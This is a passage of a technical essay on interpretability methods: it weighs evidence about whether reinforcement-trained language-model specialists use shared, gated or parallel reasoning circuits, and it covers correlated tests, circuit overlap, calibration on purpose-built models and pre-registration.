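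The two overlap results barely change the probabilities, which would be 22%, 77% and 1% without them, so nearly all the evidence that distinguishes the hypotheses comes from the two interventions.

The calculation also assumes that one of the three hypotheses is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests calculating probabilities over competing explanations in this way, but treats a short list of candidates as an assumption, not a finding. Mixtures of the hypotheses are likely here, so the list should include at least one. Suppose the four results have likelihoods of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 under a mixture. If the mixture has the same prior probability as each of the other hypotheses, its final probability is 23%, and that of the gated hypothesis falls from 81% to 62%.

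### Why correlated tests make this overconfident

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the results are independent given each hypothesis. If they aren't, the same evidence can be counted more than once. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) illustrates this mistake with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it.

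Two results are correlated in this way if a hidden cause can produce both, as *ANCHOR* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose the cause is present half the time, and each result occurs 90% of the time when it is present and 10% when it is absent. Each result then has a 50% chance. Under independence, both would occur 25% of the time, but the actual figure is

0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41

The test results in the example could easily have such a cause. Suppose the circuits are parallel, but the components identified as the mathematics circuit are a bottleneck that both domains use. They would be active in both domains, and removing them would harm both. A signal that makes the model write more could look like a gate on them.

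If this mistake has a 10% chance of occurring and always produces all three results, their joint likelihood under parallel circuits is at least 0.1. Multiplying the table's figures gives 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003. Replacing 0.003 with 0.1 raises the probability of parallel circuits from 0.6% to 17%, if the products for the other two hypotheses stay the same.

Even a slight correlation between observations can weaken their combined evidence. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing* (2026) examines qualitative evidence, such as several statements from one interview. In its main example, the evidence favours one hypothesis over another by a factor of 20.67 if the observations are independent. The factor falls to 13.78 at a correlation of 0.02 and to 2.21 at 0.30.

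The safest remedy is to count results that could share a cause as one result, using their joint likelihood. New evidence should come from a different base model, training run, problem set or circuit-finding method. Even ten tests on one pair of specialists provide evidence only about the two training runs that produced them.

### Three conflicting patterns

Suppose mathematics and code use many of the same neurons, but a checking direction from mathematics has no effect on code. After ruling out a poor choice of layer or strength, the experimenter can hold the code gate open and apply the direction again. If it now works, the results fit gating. If it still fails, the shared neurons may store different features for each domain.

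The direction may also carry the wrong operation. Desai and Pendharkar studied weekdays, months and other cycles, and found that the items of each cycle formed a circle in the model's internal activity, but activity still transferred much better between tasks that required the same shift. A detailed measure of how similarly two circuits moved items around their circles barely correlated with how well activity transferred (0.03). A direction meaning "recalculate this product" could therefore fail on a program even if both domains share a checking circuit. Averaging over many kinds of mathematical error should give a more general direction.

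The opposite conflict arises when circuits overlap little but turn out to be interchangeable. Makou, Niu and colleagues call this phantom specialisation in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). They had five small models copy sequences, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer was D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and searched for the circuit three times for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control.

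The searches on different bands mostly found different samples of connections from one mechanism. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had a Jaccard overlap of 0.37, close to the 0.39 between two searches on the same band, so the low overlap is weak evidence for separate circuits. The researchers also took the connections that appeared in only one band's circuit and added them to the connections common to all bands. Across the five models, the average accuracy gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band where the search had found those connections.

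Circuits that really differ can have a similar overlap. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for different versions of the same task, one of which requires a model to track which items belong together. Two of these circuits had an overlap of 0.46, but on the second circuit's version of the task, the first circuit reproduced only 39% of the model's normal behaviour, while the second reproduced 93%. An overlap of about 0.4 therefore cannot be interpreted until someone runs each domain's problems through the other domain's circuit.

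In the third pattern, removing the mathematics circuit harms performance on code, but training on mathematics doesn't improve it. A closed code gate could hide the improvement, or the ablation could have damaged a bottleneck. Training could also have extended the machinery both domains use with a part that only mathematics needs.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows what this last case might look like. Sheng and Fu trained transformers from scratch to predict the next step of short logic proofs. Simple proofs needed one rule, such as combining *p* and *q* into "*p* and *q*", while compound proofs needed several. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on compound proofs only.

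The researchers removed the parts of each compound circuit that lay outside the circuits for its simple rules. In a model with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, accuracy on compound proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the matching simple proofs stayed above 99%. The compound proofs therefore needed parts that the simple proofs did not, although both used the same rules. Comparisons between smaller sets of these parts and matched sets from the rest of the circuit gave results that varied by task. The ablation can't show whether reinforcement learning created the extra parts.

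To tell the three explanations apart, the experimenter can first open the code gate in both the base model and the specialist. If code performance improves more in the specialist, that suggests the gate was hiding the improvement. If the gains are the same, the experimenter can remove the parts found only in the trained mathematics circuit. Removing an added part should erase much of the mathematics gain with little effect on code, whereas removing a bottleneck should harm both.

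### Calibration on models with a known answer

The likelihoods in the Bayesian example are guesses, but an experimenter can estimate them by building models that have shared, gated or parallel circuits by design, running every test on them, and counting how often each result occurs.

*Tracr* (2023) converts a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so its builder knows the whole circuit. According to the paper, nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues produced more realistic models by training small transformers to follow a chosen circuit and preventing all other parts from affecting the output. This rules out backups outside the circuit, so ablation is easier to interpret than in an ordinary model.

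An experimenter could test the three hypotheses with two artificial domains that require the same operation, such as applying replacement rules to strings of letters in one and strings of digits in the other.

| Layout | How to build it | What to confirm first |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Translate both domains into a common code before one reasoning block | Removing the block ruins both domains |
| Domain-gated | Do the same, but multiply the block's output by a number that depends on the domain | Changing the number changes how strongly the block acts |
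| Parallel | Let each domain's problems train only its own block | Removing either block ruins only one domain |

For the last row, the experimenter can use the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024), which masks gradients so that chosen data update only a chosen region of the network. The mask doesn't control which regions the model uses after training, so the experimenter still has to confirm the separation by ablation.

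Makou and colleagues show why this confirmation matters. They trained ten small transformers in which the first token told the model whether to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Seven learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads in the later layers impaired only copying, and removing MLP blocks there impaired only recall.

The researchers then ran their usual circuit search on these six models, using criteria they had set in advance for detecting separate circuits. All six models met the criteria. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and those for different rules by 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate circuits when they exist, at least in tiny models. This calibrates only the parallel column, because the researchers didn't build a gated version of one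 common circuit.

Suppose the experimenter builds 20 shared-circuit models and the gate test wrongly detects a gate in nine of them. The likelihood of detecting a gate under the shared hypothesis is then 0.45 instead of the invented 0.2, which lowers the probability of gating in the Bayesian example from 81% to 66%.

Calibration should also include a case with nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. The equivalent here is a transformer with random weights. If the search finds a reasoning circuit there, finding one in a trained model is weak evidence.

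### Hard-routed reasoning adapters

Tiny transformers don't write long solutions, so the experimenter also needs a test with a known answer in a real language model. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) provide suitable material in *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*. They used RLVR to train five LoRA adapters for Llama 3 models, each on a single dataset covering grade-school mathematics, science questions, medical questions, reading comprehension or grammar. They then froze the adapters and trained a router that applies exactly one of them to each token, at full strength.

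In the 3-billion-parameter model, the combined system averaged 72.1% on the five tests, compared with 72.7% for the separate adapters. The 1-billion-parameter model is less suitable for calibration because RLVR produced much weaker adapters (32.6%) than supervised fine-tuning did (49.2%).

In such a system, the changes from RLVR are parallel by construction. The domains may still use common reasoning circuits, because every adapter is attached to the same frozen base model. Removing the mathematics adapter should eliminate the mathematics gain without affecting the other domains, while removing a circuit from the base model could harm all five. Anyone who concluded from a set of tests that the circuits are entirely separate would be confusing the parts that training changed with the parts that the domains use.

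The adapters also show a weakness in comparing changed weights. Each adapter adds the product of two small matrices to the same MLP weights, so it can change nearly all of them. The overlap of changed weights would then be close to 1, even though no two adapters ever act on the same token.

While training the router, Molavi and colleagues also trained a small attention adapter that all the domains use, so some of the change could be in that adapter. A simpler version avoids this problem by having a separate classifier choose one adapter for the whole prompt. The classifier identified the dataset 99.7% of the time, and this version averaged 72.8%, slightly more than the router. The simpler version is the better choice for calibration on prompts from a single domain.

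Soft routing would make the known answer less clear, because it applies two adapters at once. In a test on the mathematics problems, the stronger adapter had an average weight of 0.71 and the other had 0.29.

An experimenter could build the other two layouts with the same tools. For a shared change, they would train one adapter on all the domains and always apply it at full strength. For a gated change, they would multiply that adapter's output by a number computed from the residual stream, such as 1 on mathematics and 0.2 on code. They should train all the adapters with the same settings, as *Adaptive Minds* (2025) does for adapters trained by the same method, so that differences between them reflect the domain.

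Even a careful calibration may not carry over to ordinary RLVR. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each group, they matched how strongly the models showed the quirk, but interpretability methods still found it much more easily in some models than in others. One method, which trains a language model to describe another model's activity, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in these models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the quirk from another model's answers. They recommend testing on models built in many ways, so each of the three layouts needs several versions.

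### What to fix in advance

Every test involves choices that can change the verdict, and an experimenter who makes them after seeing the results can favour one hypothesis without intending to. The plan should fix at least the following:

- Units: whether a part is a block, a head, a neuron or a feature, and whether keeping a part also keeps all its outgoing connections. Li and Subramani found that the choice between blocks and neurons could reverse the conclusion. In the largest model that Makou and colleagues studied, keeping every outgoing connection raised the accuracy of the circuit's common core by 85 percentage points.
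- Thresholds: how large a change counts, how many parts enter a circuit, and how much damage counts as harm. One possible rule is that ablation harms code if the excess damage there is at least half of that on mathematics and its confidence interval excludes zero.
- Controls: random sets of matching parts, random directions of equal length, format-only training and a model with random weights. The plan should also reserve separate problems for finding the circuit and for testing it.
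- Seeds: at least three training runs per domain, with several circuit searches and dictionaries for each. The experimenter should report all of them, including runs in which the effect did not appear.

The plan should also state how ties will be broken. For two of their models, Sheng and Fu compared the ten attention heads that had the most selected connections and found an overlap of 0.67. But many heads had equal counts, and the program chose among them by their order in a list, which favoured the same heads in both models. When the researchers broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.
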